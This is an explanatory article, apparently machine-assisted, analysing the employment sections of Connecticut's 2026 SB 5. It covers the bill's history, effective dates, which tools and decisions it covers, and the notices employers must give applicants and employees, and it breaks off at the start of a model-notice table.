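# Connecticut's SB 5 rules on automated tools in employment decisions

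## What the law is, how it passed and when it takes effect

Senate Bill 5 of 2026 (SB 5, or the Act) is a Connecticut law on artificial intelligence and online safety. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 27, 2026, and it became Public Act 26-15. Eight of its 39 sections (7 to 14) govern software that helps employers decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. Employers will have to tell applicants and employees when such software is used in a decision about them, and suppliers will have to give employers the information they need to do so. An employer's use of the software is not a defense to a discrimination complaint. The Act does not require anyone to test the software for bias.

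The enacted text of SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), mostly covers subjects other than automated employment decisions, such as companion chatbots, children's use of social media, and whistleblowers at companies that train the largest AI models. The official title does not mention employment. Legislators also named the bill the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, which some press reports shorten to the CART Act.

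### Software that screens, scores and ranks

An employer with several hundred applications for one job may not have the staff to read them all. Résumé-screening software extracts each applicant's work history, qualifications and skills, compares them with the job description, and produces a score. A recruiter may then read only the highest-scoring applications. *Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* (Schwartz, 2026) also mentions chat programs that screen candidates and interview platforms that analyze voice or facial expressions. After hiring, other products turn work records into performance ratings or identify candidates for promotion. *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (CBIA, 2026), from the state's business association, adds software that supports decisions on discipline and termination.

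Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, calls AI almost impossible to escape for anyone hiring or looking for work, and describes employers whose software rejects résumés before a person has seen them. The article gives no count of these employers, so it cannot show what share of Connecticut firms the Act will reach. Section 16 of the Act may help a little, because it lets legislative leaders request fellows from the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering, whose tasks include evaluating how far businesses have adopted AI. The fellows must report to the legislature by January 1, 2027.

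In discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected trait, such as race, age, sex or disability. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose a screening program lowers the score of every applicant with a two-year gap in employment. If women in the applicant pool have more such gaps because more of them left work to raise children, the program will lower their scores more often, even though it has no field for sex and nobody at the company intends to exclude women. The employer would then have to justify the rule by the needs of the job.

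Discrimination complaints go to a state agency, the Connecticut Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities (the Commission). The Act's notice rules fall under the Unfair Trade Practices Act, Connecticut's general consumer-protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive conduct in business. So a single hiring tool can raise questions under two laws, one about whether the employer gave proper notice and the other about whether the outcome was discriminatory.

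### Three years of bills

SB 5 was the third attempt by its main author, Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford who co-chairs the legislature's General Law Committee. His 2024 and 2025 bills were much broader. They targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment that results from automated decisions, in employment, healthcare, housing and other high-risk settings, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*. The Senate passed both bills, but the House didn't take them up because Lamont threatened a veto.

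Lamont, a former business executive, objected that separate state AI laws would create a patchwork and that strict rules could make Connecticut less competitive. Maroney tried to compromise with him in 2025. A last-minute deal got that year's bill through the Senate, but the veto threat still kept it from becoming law (CT Mirror, 2026). Maroney salvaged some housing protections that year by putting them in an update of the state's data-privacy law.

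In 2026 Maroney narrowed his bill, dropping the general scheme for high-risk settings and concentrating on workers, companion chatbots and whistleblowers. He also added material from two bills that Lamont had requested, Senate Bill 86 and House Bill 5037, including limits on children's social media use and a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies could test products under lighter rules. CT Mirror (2026), reporting on the final vote, took these additions as a sign that the governor would now let his own proposals pass or fail with Maroney's. Maroney also made cuts as part of the bargain. For instance, he removed a duty to explain adverse decisions because the governor's office asked him to.

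Lamont could accept disclosure rules for employers alongside measures he wanted more, so the passage of SB 5 is weak evidence that he had come to support the earlier bills. The title of his announcement, the State of Connecticut's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), refers only to protections for children, and his statement in it starts with social media companies and mentions workers only briefly.

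Business groups remained critical of the bill. CBIA warned its members of "costly new compliance obligations". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told Pluribus News that the bill was overly broad and would affect common tools such as customer-service chat and productivity software. Maroney replied that the bill was mainly about transparency and disclosure, and that many of its requirements came from existing law. His description fits the employment sections well. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), advising businesses for the law firm Holland & Knight in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, also found a focus on disclosure, with no duty to carry out risk assessments or set up internal governance. The trade group's complaint is harder to judge without the Act's definitions, which exclude much everyday software as long as it does not influence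 a decision about a worker.

### The dates of passage and signature

Law firms and reporters give conflicting dates for the Act, but the bill history of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) resolves most of the differences. The General Law Committee held its public hearing on March 4 and approved a substitute text on March 16. That text reached the Senate on April 2 as File 338. On April 21 the Senate adopted an amendment that replaced the whole bill, then passed the amended bill 32 to 4. The House passed the same text on May 1, 131 to 17.

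The bill therefore won final passage on May 1. The legislature numbered it Public Act 26-15 on May 11, which some law firms give as the date of passage. It went to Lamont on May 14, and he signed it on May 27, according to both the bill history and the last page of the enacted text. Some law-firm summaries give May 29 as the signing date, but the history has no entry for that day.

Giella dates the signing to June, probably because of a ceremony. The Connecticut Senate Democrats' press advisory, *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026), invited reporters to watch Lamont sign the bill on June 2, six days after he had approved it.

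Some of the errors about what the Act requires come from summaries of the committee version, which had been public for almost three weeks when the Senate replaced it. The section numbers also changed. The layoff disclosure was section 34 when the state's labor commissioner submitted testimony in March, but it is section 26 in the Act.

### Eight sections and two starting dates

Section 7 defines the Act's terms, including "automated employment-related decision technology" (a covered tool) and "employment-related decision" (a covered decision), which includes hiring, promotion, discipline and discharge. Section 8 requires the developer, usually the software supplier, to give the deployer, usually the employer, the information it needs for its own notices. Section 9 requires a plain-language statement that a person is dealing with a covered tool (the interaction disclosure). Section 10 requires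 a written notice with six items, which must arrive before the employer decides (the pre-decision notice). Section 11 protects trade secrets, and section 12 gives enforcement to the attorney general alone. Sections 13 and 14 amend the state's employment discrimination law. Under both, using a covered tool is not a defense, and the Commission or a court may consider anti-bias testing, meaning checks on whether a tool disadvantages protected groups. Section 13 covers race, age, sex, disability and many other traits, and section 14 covers sexual orientation and civil union status.

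All eight sections are labeled "Effective October 1, 2026". The discrimination provisions contain no other effective date. The label is misleading for the disclosure duties, because sections 8, 9 and 10 each apply only to tools deployed on or after October 1, 2027.

| Date | What applies from then | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | No defense based on use of a covered tool; anti-bias testing may count as evidence (sections 13 and 14) | Employers facing a complaint |
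| October 1, 2026 | Layoff disclosure (section 26) | Employers filing federal layoff notices |
| October 1, 2027 | Information for deployers (section 8) | Developers |
| October 1, 2027 | Interaction disclosure and pre-decision notice (sections 9 and 10) | Deployers |

The start date of suppliers' duties causes the most confusion. Schwartz, for example, correctly dates the employer's two notices from October 2027 but lists "the developer–deployer allocation provisions" among the rules that take effect in October 2026. That matches section 8's stated effective date, but suppliers' obligations under it start a year later. Section 8 covers only a tool "that is deployed in the state on or after October 1, 2027", and it requires suppliers to provide what employers need for notices that aren't due before that date. Suppliers and employers can agree in contracts on what the supplier will provide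 sooner, and many probably should, given how long software contracts run.

News coverage can mislead applicants in the same way. Giella wrote in December 2026 that the Act went into effect in October and requires companies to tell applicants about their use of AI. An applicant who read this and then heard nothing from an employer might suspect a violation, but the employer's silence would not violate this Act until October 2027.

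The discrimination provisions already apply to employers. They have no cutoff based on when a program was deployed, so they cover a screening program that a company installed years ago as well as one it buys tomorrow. An applicant who complains to the Commission today can invoke section 13 even though the employer never had to mention the software. However, applicants who do not know that a program ranked them are unlikely to complain about it.

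The 2027 date is also ambiguous because Section 7 defines "deploy" as putting a tool "into use". An employer that installs a résumé screener in August 2027 and is still running it in 2029 could argue that it put the tool into use before the cutoff and owes no notice to anyone. The wording of the pre-decision notice lends this argument some support, since the first required item is that the employer "has deployed" a covered tool, which suggests that deployment is a completed act.

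The law probably also covers tools put into service before the cutoff date. Section 10 applies to an employer that deploys a tool "to generate any output" for a decision about a particular employee or applicant, which happens again with every decision. The words "is deployed" in section 8 also fit a tool that is already running. If earlier tools were exempt, a company could rush its software into service in September 2027 and perhaps escape the rules permanently, a result a court would have reason to resist. Still, the drafters could have avoided the question by writing "uses". Relying on the exemption would be risky for an employer.

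The attorney general may let violators correct violations that occur by the end of 2027, which covers only the first three months of the new duties.

These rules and dates could change if the legislature amends the text that Lamont approved on May 27, 2026. It has a full regular session, from January to June 2027, before the disclosure duties begin. The Act also creates an AI working group whose tasks include proposing legislation, and the group's report is due by February 1, 2027, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). Maroney told Pluribus News that the bill was "a start" and that he would like to do more.

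### The separate duty to report AI-related layoffs

Section 26 is separate from the rules on covered tools. It builds on the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires employers with 100 or more full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page, the main thresholds are a closing in which at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs, a layoff of 50 to 499 who make up at least a third of a site's workforce, or a layoff of 500 or more at one site. Since October 1, 2026, an employer that files such a notice with the state Labor Department must also state whether the job cuts are connected with its own use of AI or with "another technological change". This requirement applies whether or not software helped choose who lost their jobs. Layoffs too small to require federal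 notice are exempt.

Under Section 26, the labor commissioner decides the form of the disclosure. In late November 2026, almost two months after the duty began, the department's instructions still listed only the usual contents of a notice: the site, the dates, the number of workers and a contact person. They included no question about AI and no form for answering one. The commissioner, Bartolomeo (2026), had earlier asked legislators in *March 4, 2026 General Law Committee, SB 5* for further discussion to make sure the requirement would not add to the department's costs.

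The statute combines AI and "another technological change" in one question. If the form does the same, a "yes" could refer to a chatbot or a new conveyor belt. Section 26 contains no penalty, and the enforcement clause in section 12 does not cover it.

Giella's article of December 3, 2026 covers the Connecticut duty but reports no filings under it. New York's labor department added a similar question in 2025, and in the following year, according to Giella, no layoff notice there cited AI. Either AI was not behind those layoffs or employers were not reporting it. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide attributed to AI in 2026 through November, 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded, which makes the first explanation harder to accept. These national figures suggest that companies speak more freely about AI in public than on a government form,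 though they do not prove that any New York employer gave a false answer. Connecticut has so far given its employers less guidance than New York did.

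## Which tools and which decisions are covered

An employer owes the Act's notices only if its software counts as a covered tool and the software plays a part in a covered decision. Section 7 of the text that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted settles both points through a set of definitions that refer to one another. Put in order, they make five tests:

1. The technology processes personal data.
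2. It uses computation to produce an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation.
3. The output is a substantial factor, meaning that it "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision.
4. The decision is a covered one, such as hiring, promotion, discipline or discharge.
5. No exclusion applies.

Section 7 covers "any technology" that meets the definition's tests. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, although other parts of the Act rely on a definition of AI in section 17. A fixed rule that rejects every applicant without a driver's license can therefore count, as can a language model. An employer that reviews only the products it bought as "AI" will probably miss some covered tools.

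### Personal data and public profiles

Section 7 uses the definition of "personal data" in section 42-515 of the general statutes, the definitions section of Connecticut's consumer privacy law. The term means information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person, excluding de-identified data and publicly available information.

Résumés, test answers, interview recordings and attendance records all count as personal data. Résumés still count with the names removed. Under the statute, data are de-identified only if nobody can reasonably link them to a person and the holder publicly commits not to try. An employer that hides names from its screening software still has to match scores to applicants to invite them to interviews, so the data remain linkable.

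Suppose a company buys software that scores people for a sales job using only their networking profiles, which are open to everyone. If every input is publicly available information, the software processes no personal data, and the company owes no notice, however much weight it gives the score.

The legislature narrowed this gap in a separate privacy law that Lamont signed on the same day as SB 5. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) rewrote section 42-515, effective October 1, 2026. Publicly available information no longer includes personal data that someone creates by combining public information with other personal data. It also excludes what people post on a website with a reasonable expectation of privacy, such as posts limited to a chosen audience. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*, a guide to the year's privacy bills, lists both among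 several changes that narrow the term.

So once hiring software joins a public profile to an application, the combined record is personal data. Most software that consults public profiles about applicants will do this, if only to match the profile to the right person. A tool fed only public profiles probably escapes the notice rules, and one that searches for people who have not applied could work that way. A score attached to someone's name could be considered new, nonpublic information about that person, which would make storing it a form of processing personal data, but the privacy law offers little support for this reading. Its amended right of deletion lists inferences drawn from certain public information separately from personal data, which suggests that legislators did not assume personal data included those inferences.

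A court is unlikely to apply the privacy law's exemption for employment data to SB 5, though an employer might argue for it. The exemption, as compiled in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Data Privacy and Security* (2026), covers data about job applicants and employees that an organization collects and uses in that context. Section 7 borrows only the privacy law's definition of the term, and importing the exemption too would leave SB 5's notice rules applying to almost nothing.

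### Outputs and ordinary software

Almost any output qualifies, because the list in section 7 ends with "other information". A written summary or a chart can count as well as a score. The exclusions for technology are much narrower than they appear on a quick reading.

One exclusion covers everyday software, including word processors, spreadsheets, databases, calculators, spam filters and spellcheckers. It applies only "insofar as" the software does not make or materially influence a covered decision. A spreadsheet that stores applicants' phone numbers is outside the Act, but the Act covers one that uses a formula to award points for each qualification and sorts applicants by their totals, at least if the manager hires from the top of the list.

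The Act also excludes information that is "purely descriptive, diagnostic or statistical in nature", unless someone relies on it to make or materially influence a decision. A table of sales per employee can therefore fall under the Act if a manager uses it to choose whom to dismiss. The law firm Proskauer omits this condition from its summary for employers, so someone who read only the summary could conclude that such a table is never covered. The summary also omits the limit on the exclusion for everyday software.

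The remaining exclusion covers systems whose use is "incidental" to making a decision, a term Section 7 does not define. Natural examples are video-call software used for an interview and a calendar program used to schedule it. This exclusion has no condition about influence, so it could in theory exempt a tool that otherwise meets the definition. But it's hard to see how an output could change the outcome of a hiring decision and still be incidental to it. Employers who rely on an exclusion will usually end up arguing about whether the output affected the decision.

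### Covered decisions and the missing word "recruit"

A covered decision is one to hire, promote, discipline or discharge someone, renew their employment, or select them for training or an apprenticeship. Decisions about tenure or the "terms, privileges or conditions of employment" also count. A decision is covered only if the employer bases it on the individual's personal data. Pay is probably covered, since salary is clearly a term of employment, but section 7 does not name it. An employer could argue that the notice rules omit pay on purpose, because section 13, on discrimination, lists "compensation" separately from terms and conditions.

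The definition excludes decisions that produce only a nonmaterial change in someone's tasks, responsibilities, hours or assignments. It also excludes decisions about workplace health and safety, "scheduling and planning", or productivity monitoring. Because these exclusions apply to decisions rather than software, an employer may have to give notice for one use of a program but not for another.

The definition also omits the word "recruit". The Senate adopted it in place of a broader definition in the committee version. Mintz (2026), another law firm, tells employers they face a detailed statutory framework if they rely on AI for "recruiting, screening, or workforce management". This is right about screening, but including recruiting makes it too broad.

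SB 5's notice requirement does not cover people who never see a targeted job advertisement. An advertising platform might show a warehouse job mostly to men under 40. Women and older people who do not see the advertisement do not apply, so the employer makes no decision about hiring them, and section 10 requires notice only to "an employee or applicant". Connecticut's existing discrimination statute, parts of which section 13 reprints, gives them some protection. It bans advertising jobs in a way that restricts employment so as to discriminate by race, age, sex and other traits. But people rarely learn about advertisements they did not see.

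Software that finds candidates in a database raises a similar problem. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search more than 180,000 CVs and can also consult a list of candidates that an AI system recommends. People in such a database may know nothing about the job. If a Connecticut recruiter worked this way, those people would probably become applicants only after the recruiter contacted them, when the software had already made its selection.

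Screening actual applications is different, because an employer that rejects an application has decided not to hire that person. The notice has to go to everyone under consideration, because it is due before the decision, when the employer does not yet know whom it will choose. A very literal reader could still limit it to successful candidates, because section 7 refers to a decision "to hire", whereas section 13 refers to a refusal to hire. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the bill also introduces the contents of the notice with the words "If the decision is not adverse", but the enacted text contains no such condition.

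Applicants whom the software screens out get no later decision, although an employer might also argue that a shortlist is only a preliminary step because a manager makes the hiring decision afterward. Section 7 also lists a "constraint" as an example of a substantial factor, and that word fits a filter that removes people before a manager chooses.

### Predicting whether an output will matter

The main difficulty in section 7 is timing. The employer must give notice before it decides, but whether an output "meaningfully alters the outcome" seems to depend on what happens afterwards.

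Proskauer notes that the Act does not define what it means to "meaningfully alter" a decision. Suppose a manager reads 30 applications and prefers Ana's, then sees that the software also ranks her first, and hires her. The ranking did not alter the decision. If the software had ranked Ana 25th, the manager might have hired someone else, and the ranking would then have altered the outcome. Nobody could have known beforehand which would happen. Proskauer expects the answer to depend on the facts, and more on how the employer actually uses a product than on its label.

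Section 10 partly solves this problem because it applies when an employer deploys a covered tool to generate output "for the purpose of making" a decision, and an employer knows its own purpose in advance. But the software must first qualify as a covered tool, and that definition still requires an output that "is a substantial factor".

A more workable reading depends on the output's role in the employer's process. If managers receive a ranking that is meant to inform their choices and can be expected to change some of them, it counts even when a manager happens to agree with it. This reading makes timely notice possible, which is a good reason for a court to adopt it. The wording of section 7 weighs somewhat against it, however, because it refers to the outcome of a decision "concerning an individual".

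Prediction is even harder when recruiters can choose whether to use a tool. Recruiters at Jobindex decide job by job whether to look at the AI recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seems or which industry it is in. An employer whose recruiters work this way would not know, when applications arrive, whether software will play any part. The simplest solution is to notify all applicants. Sections 7 to 12 do not penalize unnecessary notices, and a cautious employer will probably send too many. A less cautious employer may send none and say that its software only advises while its recruiters decide.

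### How far people follow a program's advice

The strength of that defense depends on how independent the recruiters are. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested people's independence with an online experiment involving 528 participants in the United States.

Each participant completed four rounds of résumé screening. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. A separate panel had rated the work histories beforehand so that the researchers could pick four of about equal quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds,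 participants had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, which revealed a preference.

Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, in random order, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés, and reversed its direction for some participants. The severely biased recommendations included candidates from only one group. After exclusions, including some rounds with an error in the recommendations, 1,526 rounds remained.

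| Advice shown | Recommendations favoring white candidates | Participants' predicted probability of favoring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs, where the probability of favoring white candidates was 41 percent without advice, 85 percent when the system recommended only white candidates, and 14 percent when it recommended no white candidates. Doubting the advice did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who called it poor were still 44.6 percent less likely to favor white candidates for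 highly paid jobs when the system recommended only non-white candidates. In an exploratory analysis, previous hiring experience did not help explain participants' choices.

This experiment is close to the comparison that section 7 calls for, because it compares decisions made with an output to similar decisions made without one. Severe bias toward white candidates changed the result for highly paid jobs by about 41 percentage points, which would ordinarily be understood as a meaningful alteration. But the conditions made it easy to follow the system's advice. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following it. They were also paid volunteers with no responsibility for the new hire, and they had roughly a minute for each qualified résumé. A recruiter who sees a low score for the one outstanding candidate has much more reason to object. The experiment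 supports the view that advice often decides close cases, but it doesn't show how often advice decides other cases.

Close cases are common enough in hiring that this considerably weakens the "our recruiters decide" defense. Many employers could raise that defense, since Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 Resume Builder figure that only 21 percent of companies reject applicants without human review. An employer that wants better evidence could run a small trial, giving recruiters some files with the score and comparable files without it. If their choices didn't differ, the employer would have decent grounds for saying the score is not a substantial factor, and would know this before any notice was due. The Act does not require such a trial, and a firm that hires three people a year could not run one.

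### Five examples

A Hartford accounting firm receives 400 applications, and its software ranks them against the job description. The recruiter reads only the top 40. This use of the software meets every test because résumés are personal data, a ranking is an output, hiring is a covered decision, and the ranking decided the outcome for the 360 people whose applications nobody read. The firm should notify all 400 applicants because it cannot know in advance who will fall below the cut. It would have a stronger case for not sending notice if the recruiter read every application and wrote an assessment before seeing the ranking, though the recruiter could still revise the assessment afterward.

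Whether an interview chatbot is covered depends on what it does. A retail chain might use one to ask applicants about their experience and availability. If the chatbot scores the answers, or rejects people who cannot work weekends, it is a covered tool. The chain must then give the pre-decision notice and, unless the automation is obvious, the interaction disclosure. If the chatbot only books interviews, its use is incidental and the chain doesn't have to give either, because section 9 is limited to covered tools. A chatbot that writes a one-paragraph summary of each conversation but gives no score is harder to classify. It is probably covered, because the summary is "other information" and a manager who reads it instead of the transcript depends on what the chatbot included.

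A program that assigns weekly shifts in a shop is the clearest case for an exclusion, since section 7 excludes decisions about "scheduling and planning". It is uncertain whether this exclusion covers large cuts in hours. Suppose the program cuts a cashier from 38 hours a week to 12 because it predicts that she will sell less than her colleagues. She can argue that the cut changes the terms of her employment and is not just scheduling, because section 7 separately excludes nonmaterial changes in hours, which would be largely unnecessary if every change in hours were scheduling. The employer can answer that the scheduling exclusion is not limited to nonmaterial changes, and both readings are reasonable.

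An employer may collect productivity scores long before it uses them against anyone. For example, a warehouse might use handheld scanners to record how many items each worker picks, and a program to turn the records into a weekly score. Watching the scores and moving staff between aisles falls under the exclusions for productivity monitoring and minor changes in assignments. Six months later, the warehouse dismisses the ten workers with the lowest scores. Dismissal is a covered decision, and the warehouse can't call the scores purely descriptive because it relied on them. It might argue that the dismissals were decisions "with respect to" productivity monitoring, but if that were enough, the Act would not cover discipline or dismissal for low output, where a score is most likely to be used. The better view is that the exclusion ends when the employer uses the score to decide who stays. The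 warehouse must then notify the workers before it decides whom to dismiss, even though it told them nothing when it began collecting the data. An employer that might use monitoring scores this way would be wise to give notice at the start.

In the last example, a manager pastes three résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks which candidate is strongest. The résumés are personal data, and the answer is a recommendation about hiring. Section 7 does not require the supplier to have designed the product for hiring, so the chatbot becomes a covered tool if its answer meaningfully alters the choice. The manager's employer is probably the deployer, although its human resources department may not know about the conversation. The employer also can't expect much help from the chatbot's supplier, whose duty to provide information under section 8 depends on how the product was marketed, configured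 or sold. A written policy on chatbots may therefore matter more for compliance than an inventory of purchased software. The company could forbid such use or mention it in the notice that every applicant receives.

### Software installed before October 2027

Several published readings conflict with the argument, based on the Act's definition of "deploy", that software installed before October 1, 2027 is exempt from the notice duties. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's April 22 analysis describes duties for businesses that "use", rather than "deploy", these technologies from October 1, 2027. The analysis came out between the Senate and House votes, so it is some evidence of what legislators understood the bill to mean.

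Law firms read the date the same way. In *Connecticut's New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology*, Evans, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) apply both notices to "the use of" covered tools on or after October 1, 2027. Proskauer says the suppliers' duty extends to tools "in use" in Connecticut by then. None of these readings binds a court, and none addresses the definition of "deploy" that creates the doubt.

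Software updates weaken the exemption further. Suppliers of online hiring software often change their products without asking the customer to install anything. If a supplier replaces the model behind a résumé ranker in 2028, the employer arguably puts a new technology into use then. To rely on the exemption, the employer would have to show that its software was still substantially the same as what it adopted before the cutoff, which would be difficult for a company that doesn't control the updates.

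### Public employers, remote applicants and small firms

Section 7 defines a deployer as a "person doing business in the state" who deploys a covered tool in Connecticut. "Person" includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts and any "other legal entity". The deployer need not be the employer. Evans and colleagues describe deployers as generally employers or their agents, so a staffing agency that ranks candidates for its clients could have to provide notices itself.

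The definition leaves it unclear whether public employers are covered. A town or a school board is a legal entity, but people don't usually describe a town as doing business. The legislature excluded public bodies elsewhere. Section 15 of the Act, on labeling AI-generated media, leaves out federal, state and local government, and the privacy law exempts state and local agencies by name. Section 7 has no such exclusion, which favors coverage. Two points weigh against coverage. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research refers to deployers as "businesses", and sections 37 and 38 of the Act set separate rules for state agencies, including an inventory of their AI systems and impact assessments for systems they acquire. State agencies are therefore probably outside the notice rules. The position of towns and school boards is less clear, because the separate rules are for state agencies. The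 question does not affect the discrimination provision, section 13, which applies to "an employer" and not to a deployer.

Private universities and nonprofit hospitals have less room to argue that they are not covered. The privacy law exempts nonprofit organizations and institutions of higher education, but section 7 uses only that law's definitions, and both are legal entities that buy, sell and employ people in Connecticut.

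The Act's location requirements are hard to apply to remote work. Sections 9 and 10 protect an "employee or applicant for employment in the state", and a substantial factor must affect a decision "concerning an individual in the state". A nurse in New Haven who applies for a home-based job with a Texas insurer satisfies both phrases if she would work from Connecticut. The insurer would also have to do business in Connecticut and deploy the tool there. It might object that its recruiters and servers are in Texas, but a court would probably be reluctant to accept this, since any national employer could then avoid the Act by moving its recruiting staff.

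The law is less clear about people outside Connecticut who apply for jobs there. A man in Springfield, Massachusetts, who applies for an on-site job in Hartford is seeking employment in Connecticut but is not in the state when the employer decides. Read literally, the definition of a substantial factor does not include a decision about him. An employer gains little from treating him differently from other applicants for the same job, since sorting applicants by home address would probably cost more than sending him the notice. Proskauer reads the law more broadly and tells employers to comply if they accept applications from Connecticut residents. The text does not go quite that far. An Ohio restaurant with no business in Connecticut does not become a deployer just because someone in Bridgeport sends it a résumé.

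The rules may not cover independent contractors at all. Sections 9 and 10 refer to employees and applicants for employment, and section 7 defines neither term. If a delivery platform's software removes a driver from its app, the driver would first have to show that he was legally an employee.

Sections 7 to 12 of SB 5 have no exemption for small employers and set no minimum for staff, revenue or applicants. The privacy law, by contrast, has a general threshold of 35,000 consumers whose data a business handles in a year, although firms that handle sensitive data or sell personal data can be covered below that number. Under SB 5, a restaurant with six employees that hires through a job board's ranking feature has the same notice duties as an insurance company with thousands. The restaurant is less likely to know that the ranking is a covered tool, or that it can arrange by contract for the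 supplier to give the notices.

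## What applicants and employees must be told

An employer must give the interaction disclosure in section 9 only to people who deal directly with a covered tool, but it must give the written pre-decision notice in section 10 even to people who never use the tool. A voice program that interviews applicants and scores their answers requires both, while a résumé ranker that runs in the background requires only the notice.

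### The interaction disclosure

Section 9 applies to covered tools that "are intended to interact with" an employee or applicant. The Act does not define "interact". Evans and colleagues give the example of software that uses natural language and adaptive, human-like responses. Their wording closely follows the definition of a companion chatbot in section 4 of the Act, but section 9 does not use that definition. A game-based test that gets harder as the applicant does well involves no conversation, yet most people would say the applicant interacts with it. An employer that treats only chatbots and voice agents as interactive therefore takes a legal risk, even though disclosing its other tools would take only a sentence.

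The employer must "ensure that it is disclosed" that the person is interacting with the tool, so the chatbot's opening message can make the disclosure. Section 9 does not require the disclosure to be in writing, so a voice agent can make it aloud. The section also sets no exact time, though the words "is interacting" suggest the start of the conversation at the latest. King and Ray (2026), in *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment*, call it a "real-time interaction disclosure". One statement is enough, whereas section 5 requires operators of companion chatbots either to keep a notice on screen or to repeat it, at least every three hours for adults.

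The Act does not define "plain language," but the phrase should at least rule out the statutory term "automated employment-related decision technology," which would puzzle most applicants. A disclosure like this would be plain enough: "You are talking to a computer program. It scores your answers, and our recruiters use the score to decide whom to hire." Section 9 sets no reading level and does not mention translation, but an employer that runs its chatbot in Spanish could hardly call an English disclosure plain.

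The part about scoring matters because the person must be told that they are dealing with a covered tool, not just a machine. A greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ava, your virtual assistant" discloses the automation but not its role in hiring.

That point also narrows the exception in section 9, which excuses the employer when a reasonable person would find it obvious that they are interacting with a covered tool. A timed multiple-choice test on an application site probably qualifies, because applicants can see that software is marking the answers and that the marks count. A lifelike voice on the telephone does not qualify. A chat window with a cartoon robot is a harder case. The applicant can see that it is a machine but may think it only answers questions about pay and parking, so the exception, read literally, does not apply.

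Section 5 has a rule specifically for people mistaking software for a person, which applies when a reasonable user would believe they were dealing with another human being. The drafters worded section 9 differently, which favors reading it literally. A court might still be more lenient if it decided that legislators mainly wanted to keep people from making that mistake.

### The six items in the written notice

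Section 10 requires the employer to disclose the following:

1. **That it has deployed a covered tool.** One sentence is enough. "We may use AI in our recruitment process" is doubtful, because it leaves applicants guessing whether the employer uses such software at all. An employer whose recruiters consult a tool only for some jobs can state exactly that.
2. **The tool's purpose and the nature of the decision.** "To rank applications so that a recruiter can choose whom to interview" covers the purpose, and the notice should also name the job. "To improve efficiency" gives the employer's motive for buying the software and leaves out what the software is for.
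3. **The tool's trade name.** This is the name under which the supplier sells the product. If the employer built the software itself, it can give the internal name and explain that no outside supplier was involved. If a manager asks a general-purpose chatbot to compare candidates, the notice should name the chatbot.
4. **The categories of personal data the tool will analyze or process, and how the data will be assessed.** "Work history, education and licenses" names categories. "Information relevant to your application" does not. The word "process" also takes in data that the software reads but does not score, such as a home address.
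5. **The sources of the data.** These might be the résumé, a networking profile, an earlier application or, for a current employee, attendance records and a supervisor's ratings. "Third parties" alone does not identify a source.
6. **Contact information for the deployer.** A telephone number or a monitored mailbox will do. If the supplier has agreed by contract to send the notices, the contact details must still be the deployer's. Section 10 does not oblige anyone to answer.

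The fourth item is difficult because the employer must disclose "how the personal data will be assessed in reaching a decision", but the Act does not say how much detail that takes. The wording doesn't fit well with either a bare statement that an algorithm analyzes the data or a list of every input's weight. Section 10 already requires the categories of data, so a notice that lists them and adds only that software "analyzes" them leaves out half the item. The words "in reaching a decision" also cover what people do with the software's output. A full list of weights would often be a trade secret, which the Act lets an employer withhold if it says it is doing so, and few applicants could use such a list.

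A good answer would describe what the software compares the data with, what kind of output it produces, which characteristics usually raise or lower the result, and what happens to a person who scores badly. Applicants probably care most about the consequence of a low score, which the employer can describe without its supplier's help.

A description of an automated tool can be short. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a commercial interview tool that transcribes recorded answers, scores each from 0 to 5 on communication and one other trait, such as adaptability, and then averages the scores. The tool does not analyze faces or voices. An applicant could read this description in 15 seconds and would no longer have to worry about facial expressions.

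Ranking tools built on large language models are harder to describe because they have no fixed list of weighted criteria. The employer can still summarize the instructions it gives the model, and it can change sample résumés one detail at a time to see which changes affect the score.

### A vague notice beside an informative one

The right-hand column of the table below, read from top to bottom, is a complete model notice for a résumé ranker. The wording is illustrative, not official, and the accounting firm and its software, SampleRank, are invented.

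| Item | Vague version | Informative version |
|---|---|---|
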